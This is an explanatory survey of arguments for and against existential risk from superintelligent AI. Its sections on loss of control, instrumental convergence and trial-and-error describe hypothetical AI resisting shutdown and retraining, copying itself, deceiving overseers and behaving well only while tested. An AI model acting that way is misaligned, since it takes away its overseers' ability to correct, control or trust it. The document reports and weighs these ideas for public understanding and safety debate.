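# Existential risk from superintelligent AI and who should take part in governing it

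## What superintelligence and existential risk mean

Existential risk from superintelligent AI is the possibility that AI systems far more capable than people will kill humanity or permanently end its control over its own future. Some researchers and government officials consider this a serious danger, while others think it is overstated or wrongly described. People also disagree about who should help manage the risk: the few countries and companies that build the most advanced systems, all states, or the public, who would live with the result. Some of the disagreement arises because people use the same terms, including "superintelligence", to mean different things.

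### Superintelligence, general intelligence and frontier AI

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's late-1990s paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a program that only plays chess does not qualify, even if it beats the world champion. Applied to AI, the term means a system, or a group of systems, that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The definition concerns only performance, so a system could meet it without being conscious.

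Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence because it is measured against people in general rather than the best of them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores AI models from 0% to 100% using the kinds of tests psychologists give people. It concludes that the systems of 2025 were narrower than an educated person overall but far smarter on some tasks.

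*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that matching human thinking proves little, because human thinking is not general in any meaningful sense, and that the speed at which a system adapts to new tasks would be a better measure. The objection also has some force against the definition of superintelligence. A system might become dangerous by surpassing people at research, persuasion and planning while remaining poor at much else, and a strict reading of "practically every field" would exclude it.

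Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The term is defined relative to other AI systems rather than to people, and this year's frontier system will soon be an ordinary one. Frontier systems surpass experts at some hard tasks but fail at some easy ones, so they do not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, even where their best results are beyond any human.

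### Existential risk

Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines it more briefly as a risk that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", as quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*. Under both definitions, the loss must be permanent and take away most of what the future could have held.

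Extinction is the plainest case of existential catastrophe, but only if it is premature. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, and nobody would call that a catastrophe in a sense that matters for decisions. AI complicates the definition because Bostrom uses "humanity" for intelligent life that began on Earth, whatever its species, and this would include a superintelligence that killed everyone. Read literally, the first half of the definition would not cover that event, though the second half would if the machines' future lacked what people have reason to value. Most participants in the AI debate skip this puzzle and count the death of all humans as an existential catastrophe outright, which is also the ordinary meaning of the words.

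A permanent worldwide dictatorship also counts as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone survives it. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, lists "unrecoverable dystopia" beside extinction and unrecoverable collapse. In such a dystopia, civilization survives in a terrible form that nobody can change. Past dictatorships that killed millions were atrocities but not existential catastrophes, because they fell. A dictatorship would qualify only if, for some reason, no revolt, rival power or succession dispute could ever end it. People living in its first decade could not be sure whether this was the case.

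A disaster that killed a billion people would be the worst event in recorded history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. In *Existential Risks*, the 2002 paper that introduced the term, Bostrom called such dangers "endurable", meaning that the victims can recover or find ways to cope. They are now usually called global catastrophic risks, which are risks of serious worldwide harm from which humanity could still recover. The same disaster would be existential if humanity never recovered. Bostrom thought that people would probably rebuild civilization even after a nuclear war had destroyed it, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain what would prevent the rebuilding.

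Bostrom used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why the line is drawn there, even though a billion deaths would already be beyond anything governments have faced. It compares peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people would see the bigger difference between peace and the 99% war. He saw it between the 99% war and extinction, because only extinction removes all later generations. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, Bostrom calculated, that makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. Lowering the chance of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives in expectation.

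The calculation depends on assumptions that Bostrom states, chiefly that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whether or not the person already exists. Someone who cares only about people now alive will reject the calculation. For them, the step from 99% to 100% adds about 80 million deaths to about eight billion, and the majority in Parfit's example has the ranking right. But extinction is still the worst outcome on that view, and a risk of it within the lifetimes of people now alive is still worth a great deal of effort to avoid. The definition of existential risk therefore does not depend on the calculation, though the claim that such risks should outrank nearly everything else probably does.

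### How developers train a model, and why they cannot write in its goals

Programmers write the instructions for an ordinary program line by line, but today's AI models are trained on examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts and published in February of that year, describes the process. Developers start with a neural network, a large web of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. In the first stage, pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network. Whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the next output a little better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

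The resulting model has learned a lot about the world but is not yet very useful as an assistant, so developers add a second stage called post-training. In one common method, reinforcement learning, people or automatic checks score the model's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

Developers cannot write a goal directly into a model's weights. They can reward answers that look honest and instruct the finished model to be honest, but training instills whatever raises the score, which may not be honesty. Researchers still understand the inner workings of models too poorly to check what a model has learned by examining its weights.

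This can go wrong even when training seems to succeed. Sometimes the score is a poor measure of what the developers wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making more of the answers correct. In other cases the score measures the right thing, but the model still learns the wrong behavior. Researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that always lay in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned identical scores throughout training, so the researchers could not have told from the scores which of the two the system had learned.

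The general name for such failures is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. "Pursues" here describes behaviour. The game-playing AI reliably ended up in the wrong place, but it need not have wanted anything to do so.

How much a mismatch matters depends on what the system can do. A chatbot produces text, such as a list of flights, and a person decides whether to act on it. An AI agent uses software tools to carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction, so it may buy a ticket without asking first. Developers build an agent by adding software that gives a model a memory, a web browser and the use of a computer. The model makes a plan, takes a step, receives the result as new input and revises the plan, then repeats the process.

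The UN Scientific Panel, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, considers AI agents a turning point for governance. In its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel writes that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and that cases of agents breaking them are accumulating.

### Three routes to catastrophe

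The first route is misuse, in which people use AI to do harm on purpose. The United Nations panel warns that advanced systems may let novices do damage that once took expert skill, in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Most misuse, such as fraud, is not an existential risk, and a biological attack would be one only if too few people survived for humanity to recover. Powerful users may pose a greater existential risk than novices. The panel also warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture". A ruler whose police, censors and soldiers were all machines would have less reason to fear disobedience. Solving misalignment would not close this route, because an AI that did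 exactly what its user intended could still serve a dictator.

The second route is loss of control, in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. An engineer might regain control of a runaway agent within an afternoon, but researchers worry about scenarios with no clear way to recover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out three conditions for these scenarios. First, an AI system would need the abilities to undermine human control, such as deceiving its overseers and evading shutdown. Second, it would need a tendency to use those abilities against human control, either because it is misaligned or because somebody told it to, in which case this route overlaps with misuse. Third, people would have to deploy it where it could do serious damage. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing could perhaps copy itself to new machines, while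 a customer-service chatbot has no such opportunity. Experts disagree about whether all three conditions will ever hold at once. Some find human extinction by this route plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

The third route is a gradual loss of human influence, without any attack or rebellion. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers, who are also their customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge lose ground to firms that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that gain from the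 change can spend their gains on lobbying for more of it, so politics may fail to correct the market's effects. People would drop out of one decision after another, each time for a sensible local reason, until they could no longer get their way on anything important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related category, "passive" loss of control, in which over-reliance on AI undermines human control.

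Kulveit and colleagues describe two versions of a scenario in which people lose influence to AI. In the harsh version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot meet basic needs, which is clearly an existential catastrophe if it is permanent. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but lose their say. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an existential catastrophe too, because it would be an enormous loss of human potential, but whether it is one depends on how much one values humanity being in charge, as distinct from being well off. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such accounts, points out that scenarios of this kind assume that technical progress in AI continues without interruption while people lose influence. If progress stalls, or if the people losing influence interrupt it, the scenario would not fully play out.

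The routes call for different remedies. Restricting who can use a dangerous model helps against misuse by outsiders but does little about a model that its developers cannot control. Better testing might catch a misaligned system. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that even well-aligned systems, each faithfully serving its owner, would not prevent people in general from gradually losing influence.

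### What governing AI involves

Governing AI means setting rules for how developers build and use it, checking that they comply, and deciding whether development may continue. Companies now do much of this themselves. According to the United Nations panel, leading developers hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they define those thresholds themselves, without outside verification. Government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share.

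Taking part in governance can mean very different things. A country might help draft a safety standard but have no right to send inspectors or to vote on whether a training run should stop. That vote matters most if the danger is existential, because rules and inspections accomplish little when nobody can act on a bad result. It is also the power that states and companies have most reason to keep for themselves. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Most other countries depend on systems they can neither build nor inspect, though an existential catastrophe would affect their people too.

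That leaves two questions. How serious is the risk that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity or permanently end its control over its future? And who should help decide what to do about it?

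## The case that superintelligence could destroy humanity or end its control

The best-known argument that superintelligence endangers humanity has four steps: people will build AI systems much more capable than themselves, some of those systems will pursue goals that nobody intended, this will bring them into conflict with people, and people will lose. Some of the premises behind these steps are conceptual claims about what intelligence and goals are, which a reader can judge by thinking them through. Others are empirical predictions about what engineers will build and how it will behave, which only evidence can settle.

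### The intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, gave an early version of the first step in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, so people would never need to invent anything else after the first such machine.

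Good attached a condition to that last remark. The machine must be "docile enough to tell us" how to keep it under control, as quoted in a book passage on Bookmate. He also believed that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, according to a collection of quotations on organism.earth. Most of the later argument is about whether such a machine would be docile enough.

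A machine better than people at everything could, almost by definition, design better machines than people can. This doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion. If the first machine takes 12 months to design a successor, and each successor needs half as long as the one before, the steps take 12, 6 and 3 months and so on. Any number of them would fit into two years, until physical limits stopped further gains. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, the steps might take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress would slow down even though the machines kept getting smarter. Which pattern holds is an empirical question. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that self-improvement may require computing power, data and slow real-world experiments as well as intelligence.

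The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the problem for two decades, doubts that AI progress will stall near the human level. MIRI's *The Problem* notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Developers can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited how large human brains could grow. *The Problem* also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that took three days to go from knowing nothing about the board game Go to being able to beat any human player. Go is well suited to such rapid learning, though, because the rules never change and the program can play millions of games against itself, while a new drug or weapon has to work in the physical world.

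The rest of the argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith puts little weight on one and assumes only that AI systems will eventually surpass the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. A very fast rise in AI capabilities would make things worse mainly by leaving people less time to notice and correct mistakes.

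### The orthogonality thesis

According to the orthogonality thesis, a machine much cleverer than people would not necessarily be wiser or kinder. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes intelligence and final goals as axes along which possible agents can vary freely, so "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". His 2014 book *Superintelligence* has almost the same wording, as quoted in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014).

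A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could therefore be superb at all three and have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Carlsmith gives a simpler example, a program whose goal is to lose at chess. If it becomes more intelligent, it will get better at losing, and there is no reason to expect it to realise that it ought to be winning.

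Bostrom argues that high intelligence doesn't guarantee moral behavior, contrary to the objection that a truly intelligent being would work out what is morally right and do it. He could defend this with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, but he doesn't want his thesis to depend on Hume. Even if moral knowledge does motivate everyone who fully grasps it, he argues, a system might plan brilliantly and still be unable to grasp moral truths. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesdays, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at arranging his week to suit this preference.

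The thesis is a conceptual claim about which minds are possible, and it leaves open which ones people will build. Carlsmith credits the philosopher David Chalmers with the point that almost any combination of goals and intelligence might be possible in principle while, in practice, intelligence and certain goals usually go together. So the thesis removes one reason for feeling safe, but it doesn't show that AI systems will have bad goals. That requires the empirical premise that training often instills something other than what developers intended. Some philosophers reject the thesis altogether.

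### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a machine with a harmless-sounding goal, such as counting sand, would not be harmless. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", his word for tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

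His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot built only to play chess. An unplugged robot wins no more games, so a plan that keeps it running scores higher, by the robot's own measure, than one that lets its owner unplug it. Breaking into other machines also scores well, because more computing power means better chess. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that if the robot predicts that its owner will repeatedly try to unplug it, permanently stopping the owner becomes a useful step, and nothing in a goal concerned only with chess counts against murder.

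Bostrom turned this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some things raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. An agent could pursue these things without one, just as most adults file a tax return because failing to do so would get in the way of their other plans.

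The same reasoning applies to ordinary goals. Suppose a shopkeeper gives an AI agent the goal of raising this year's online sales as much as possible. If the shopkeeper switches it off in March, it can't raise sales in April, so staying on is useful. A larger advertising budget and more computing power are also useful. If the shopkeeper later decides that happy customers matter more than sales and wants to retrain the agent, retraining would lower sales, so preventing it is useful too. An agent that ranked plans purely by expected sales would rank plans with these steps highest, provided it could carry them out without being stopped. Today a shopkeeper can simply close the program, but the worry is that a more capable agent could find a way to prevent that.

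Giving an AI a more limited goal would not always help. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it might be 99.9% sure that all 32 meet the specification, and another inspection would raise that figure slightly. If inspecting them doesn't interfere with its goal, the agent will always have a reason to do it again, and to acquire more resources for doing so. This assumes that the agent always chooses whatever makes success most likely. An agent that stopped once it was sure enough would not keep acquiring resources.

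Omohundro thought that powerful AI systems would become maximizers of this kind. He relied on a theorem from economics that an agent can lose resources for nothing if its choices do not amount to maximizing some consistent measure of value. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, wasting fuel. Omohundro argued that a self-improving system would find such flaws in itself and remove them. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that seldom meets anyone who could exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them. Whether trained AI systems will come to resemble the agents the theorem describes is an empirical question that mathematics alone cannot settle.

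Instrumental convergence is the claim that if a system plans far ahead in pursuit of a goal, and nothing in the goal protects people, then power over people will often be useful to it. This claim is conceptual, and hard to dispute when stated this cautiously. Bostrom qualifies it, for instance by noting that an agent facing rivals of similar strength might gain little by seeking more resources, because the rivals may already hold them.

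### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy combined these ideas into one argument and assigned a probability to each premise. The argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, base those plans on a reasonably accurate understanding of what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power. The table lists his six premises, which all concern the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

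| Premise | Probability | Running product | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | Empirical |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Empirical |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | Empirical, with conceptual support from instrumental convergence |
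| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Empirical |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Empirical |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Conceptual and moral |

Carlsmith multiplies the six figures:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

The third premise requires only that an AI system never seek power in the situations it actually meets, so developers need not give it perfect goals. Carlsmith compares this to hiring a contractor who wants money for himself. The contractor does no harm as long as the client pays him, keeps him away from the company bank account and can take him to court. These precautions work less well against a contractor who is very good at hacking and avoiding detection.

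Carlsmith puts the third premise at only 40%, in large part because firms have strong reasons not to deploy a system that might turn on them. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, for example, cost the company about $20 billion directly, and house-cleaning robots that killed cats would not sell. But he worries that a dangerous system could behave well in testing and make a great deal of money, and that many developers will each decide for themselves whether to take the risk. The least careful may deploy first and put pressure on the others to follow.

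Carlsmith also gives the fifth premise only 40%. A trillion dollars of damage is roughly six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, but it is far short of the end of human control. To end human control, AI systems would have to obtain money, computers and perhaps human helpers while people tried to stop them, and any of these efforts could fail. Frightened governments might ban whole classes of system. Carlsmith recalls that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power.

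Raising the least probable premises can increase the result the most. Doubling either the third or the fifth premise, from 40% to 80%, doubles the product to about 10.3%, and doubling both gives 20.6%. Raising the second premise to certainty gives only 6.4%. Someone who thinks AI progress since 2021 has made the first two premises nearly certain would get about 9.9% with the other figures unchanged. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he calls his estimate unstable. In May 2022 he added a note raising it to more than 10%, but he didn't give new figures for the separate premises.

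Some critics think this method understates the risk, whatever numbers go into it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, calls the mistake the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to call any prediction more than 90% likely, so an argument can look improbable just because it has been split into many premises. Six premises at 90% each multiply to 53%, and twelve multiply to 28%. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they estimate the later ones. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, the next step might look much more likely than it does today. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, for example if a dangerous system escaped before anyone chose to deploy it.

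Carlsmith acknowledges all three problems. He adds a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit his premises, and he tries a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He admits that this is a weak check because he had grown used to his first answer. But a short argument can also mislead, because a single premise can hide several things that all have to go wrong. Carlsmith also mentions a bias towards overestimating the risk, because most of the people he discusses it with already worry about it.

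*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as narrower claims that can be compared with the evidence. One such claim is that some AI systems will be aware of whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test this claim on existing systems, but they cannot yet test the fifth premise this way.

### Yudkowsky and Soares: extinction as the default

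Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make a much stronger claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think the default result of building superhuman AI is that people lose control of it, with consequences severe enough to threaten humanity's survival. MIRI puts the probability of extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to AI built with something like today's methods, and they believe governments could still prevent the outcome by stopping development.

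Yudkowsky and Soares start from how developers make AI, which they compare to growing a plant with water and sunlight while knowing little about its biology. Developers do not design a model's weights the way an aircraft engineer designs a wing, knowing what each part is for. They can therefore have a very capable system without knowing what it will do in situations that are new to it.

They then argue that such a system will probably end up with the wrong goals. Their main evidence is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar because it led them to energy-rich food. Once people could control their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. Similarly, an AI system trained to earn human approval might end up pursuing something else that happened to accompany approval during training. With more power, it might get that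 thing in ways nobody had thought of, such as drugging people so that they express happiness.

The analogy between evolution and AI training has limits. MIRI grants that training is much less random than natural selection, though it thinks both tend to find simple solutions first and build on them. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans, did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of the process that produces AI. Evolution is evidence that selecting for one thing can produce a creature that pursues another, but we can't infer from it how far the goals of a carefully trained AI system would be from the intended ones.

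MIRI expects superintelligent systems to pursue their goals persistently, because developers are trying to build systems that complete long, difficult tasks. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans whenever an opponent interferes with them but never stops playing to win. Such persistence requires no desires or emotions. A system that is good at getting around obstacles will also be good at getting around people who try to switch it off or change its goal, unless its goal gives it a reason not to.

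A superintelligence would not need to be malicious to cause human extinction. Most people wish orangutans well, but people have destroyed much of the animals' habitat to use the land for something else. MIRI's essay *The problem* (2025), in the version on the forum LessWrong, asserts that most of the outcomes a superintelligence could pursue would be incompatible with human life. Critics object that training does not pick goals at random, so counting the possible goals is a poor way to judge which ones are likely.

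Yudkowsky and Soares think we can predict that an AI would win without knowing how, just as we can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human without knowing its moves. They think that even an AI at the level of a fairly gifted human genius could defeat humanity, because it could copy itself almost instantly and work without rest, while a human takes about 20 years to reach adulthood. But chess players start with equal forces, whereas an AI would start without an army or a factory, against people who already have both. Carlsmith adds that an AI that outperforms the best individuals would not necessarily outperform large organisations of people, who might have trustworthy AI systems on their side.

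Carlsmith's method shows how much confidence the stronger claim requires, since six premises would have to average about 98% each to multiply to 90%. Yudkowsky would reject this approach because he thinks splitting an argument into stages misleads people. In his and Soares's version, nearly everything follows from failing at one task, giving a superintelligence the right goals. Lawfare objects that they leave three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

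### Gradual disempowerment

The arguments so far all end with AI systems overpowering people. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual disempowerment in which people lose control because institutions no longer depend on them, without any revolt by AI systems.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions working for them. The first is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The second is that institutions cannot run without human work, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society where they could. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70%. The economy mostly makes things people want because people earn wages and spend them.

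Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved into more complex ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over that judgment as well. Human expertise takes years to acquire, while a company can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computers it runs on. Employers also pay minimum wages and social contributions for people but not for software. Automation speeds up further when people expect it, because fewer of them will train for jobs they think AI is about to take, and employers will then need AI more.

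The same thing could happen outside the economy. Rulers who needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies whose investment in education helped bring about democracy two generations later. A state that could run on AI would have less reason to make such investments.

Harmful ideologies have so far had a natural limit, because a movement that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. That limit would disappear if AI systems could keep an ideology going without human followers.

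The central idea is that institutions have less reason to serve people they do not need. This claim is partly conceptual and seems right, but having less reason does not mean having none. Retired people, for example, do little paid work, yet in democracies they keep their votes and pensions. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these protections come from states that still depend on everyone else. Nobody can settle the point from history, because no society has yet managed without human labour.

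The other premises are forecasts. One is that AI will replace people in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that this will not happen if progress stalls. The other is that people's loss of influence will be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues think it could be, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

### Why trial and error might not work

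Carlsmith gives reasons to doubt that people will make AI safe the way they made aircraft safe, largely by studying crashes. One is that the damage from an AI failure could keep spreading. A bridge collapse does limited harm, but an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory becomes harder to contain the longer it is loose. He thinks a power-seeking AI system would be more like the virus, because it could copy itself and would also work against attempts to stop it.

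The second reason is that a capable system may behave differently when it is being tested. If good behaviour in a test leads to deployment, and deployment would serve the system's goal, the system has a reason to behave well until the test is over. Carlsmith cites an early and very simple case. To keep simulated organisms from multiplying too quickly, the computer scientist Charles Ofria had his program test each mutant in isolation and delete it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms had no understanding of the test, but it selected for those that could pass it, and they evolved to stop copying themselves in the test environment and start again outside it.

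MIRI concludes that people will have to get superintelligence right on the "first critical try". A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 post *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* defines a critical try as one that is likely to prevent any further attempts. The post compares superintelligence to a space probe. Engineers can test every part of a probe on the ground, but they cannot reach it after launch, and a software update cannot fix every fault.

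Several researchers think this framing leaves out too much. Paul Christiano expects people to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error, and Sam Marks points out that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it. Carlsmith agrees that people can learn something from failures short of catastrophe. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied this, and that what matters is whether people will learn enough. They cite the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built with the First World War in mind and that failed in the Second.

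Both sides accept that there may be a point after which mistakes are fatal, and that earlier systems provide evidence. They disagree about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still be true of much stronger ones. Nobody can fully answer this empirical question before the stronger systems exist, but researchers can at least check whether the safety methods that worked on one generation of AI still work on the next.

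### What even a small probability would justify

The precautions a danger calls for depend on how much could be lost as well as how likely the loss is. Carlsmith argues that a facility storing a virus that could kill nearly everyone should be able to survive a nuclear attack, even though such an attack is unlikely and nobody builds ordinary bridges to that standard. He thinks the same reasoning applies to AI systems that could permanently take control from humanity. He does not find the safety record of high-security laboratories and nuclear weapons sites reassuring.

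A rough calculation shows why the probability need not be high. Suppose there is a 1% chance that superintelligence kills everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that is 80 million deaths in expectation. A precaution that lowered the chance from 1% to 0.9% would save eight million lives in expectation, before counting anyone not yet born. On this reasoning, people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 40% could support many of the same measures. (Carlsmith's own figures are for humanity losing power, which some or all people might survive.)

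The calculation only works if there is some evidence for the probability. Otherwise anyone could demand any sacrifice by inventing a terrible enough disaster. Proponents answer that 1% or 5% is not vanishingly small, and that the premises behind it are specific enough to argue about.

Precautions can also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by one year would mean six million more deaths, close to the eight million lives that the precaution was supposed to save. For someone who counts only people now alive, a long delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk substantially. Someone who also counts future generations will accept a much longer delay for a much smaller reduction, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing and a delay would not. But Good believed that human survival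 depends on building the machine early, and if he was right, waiting is an existential risk too.

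## The case that the danger is overstated

People who think the danger is overstated usually defend one of three claims: that superintelligence is far off, that it would not turn against people, or that society would contain it if it did. The best-known sceptics don't hold all three, though public debate often merges them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks AI could reach human level within 5 to 10 years, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, but he doesn't expect it to be hostile. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), focuses on speed and doubts that AI systems will improve themselves fast enough to leave people far behind. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but expect people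 to stay in charge.

Refuting one claim does not refute the others. If LeCun is wrong about motives, Thorstad may still be right about speed. But a person can find every claim plausible and still have reason to worry. Suppose someone gives each of the three a 60% chance of being true and treats them as independent. The chance that all three are false is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%, slightly above Carlsmith's original estimate of the risk. In practice the claims are linked. If AI improved itself very quickly, containment would be harder because society would have less time to prepare. And if superintelligence is merely far off, the danger is only delayed.

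### Whether AI can improve itself quickly

Thorstad argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but denies that self-improvement would then make it thousands of times more intelligent at an accelerating pace. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years, while in one of Bostrom's models it takes less than 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim of such accelerating growth starts out improbable and needs very strong evidence, because most kinds of growth eventually slow.

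One reason to think the danger is overstated is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s the figure was below one. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but only by spending far more on research as its productivity fell 18-fold. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so AI systems doing research would run into it too.

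Bottlenecks also slow growth. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth can't be sped up, the whole process is only ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build. Hardware faces physical limits too, since the best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Finally, intelligence does not grow in proportion to computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance.

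Bostrom's case for an explosion rests on a simple formula, in which "optimization power" means the effort and skill that go into improving a system, and "recalcitrance" means how hard it is to improve:

rate of intelligence change = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

If the effort a system puts into improving itself grows in step with its intelligence, and improvement stays equally difficult, its intelligence grows exponentially, though perhaps quite slowly. To get an explosion, Bostrom also assumes that improvement becomes easier as the system gets smarter. He supports this with the history of computing, supposing that capacity doubled every 18 months while the effort stayed roughly constant. Thorstad replies that the effort rose enormously and that computing capacity is not intelligence. With those corrections, the same history suggests that improvement gets harder.

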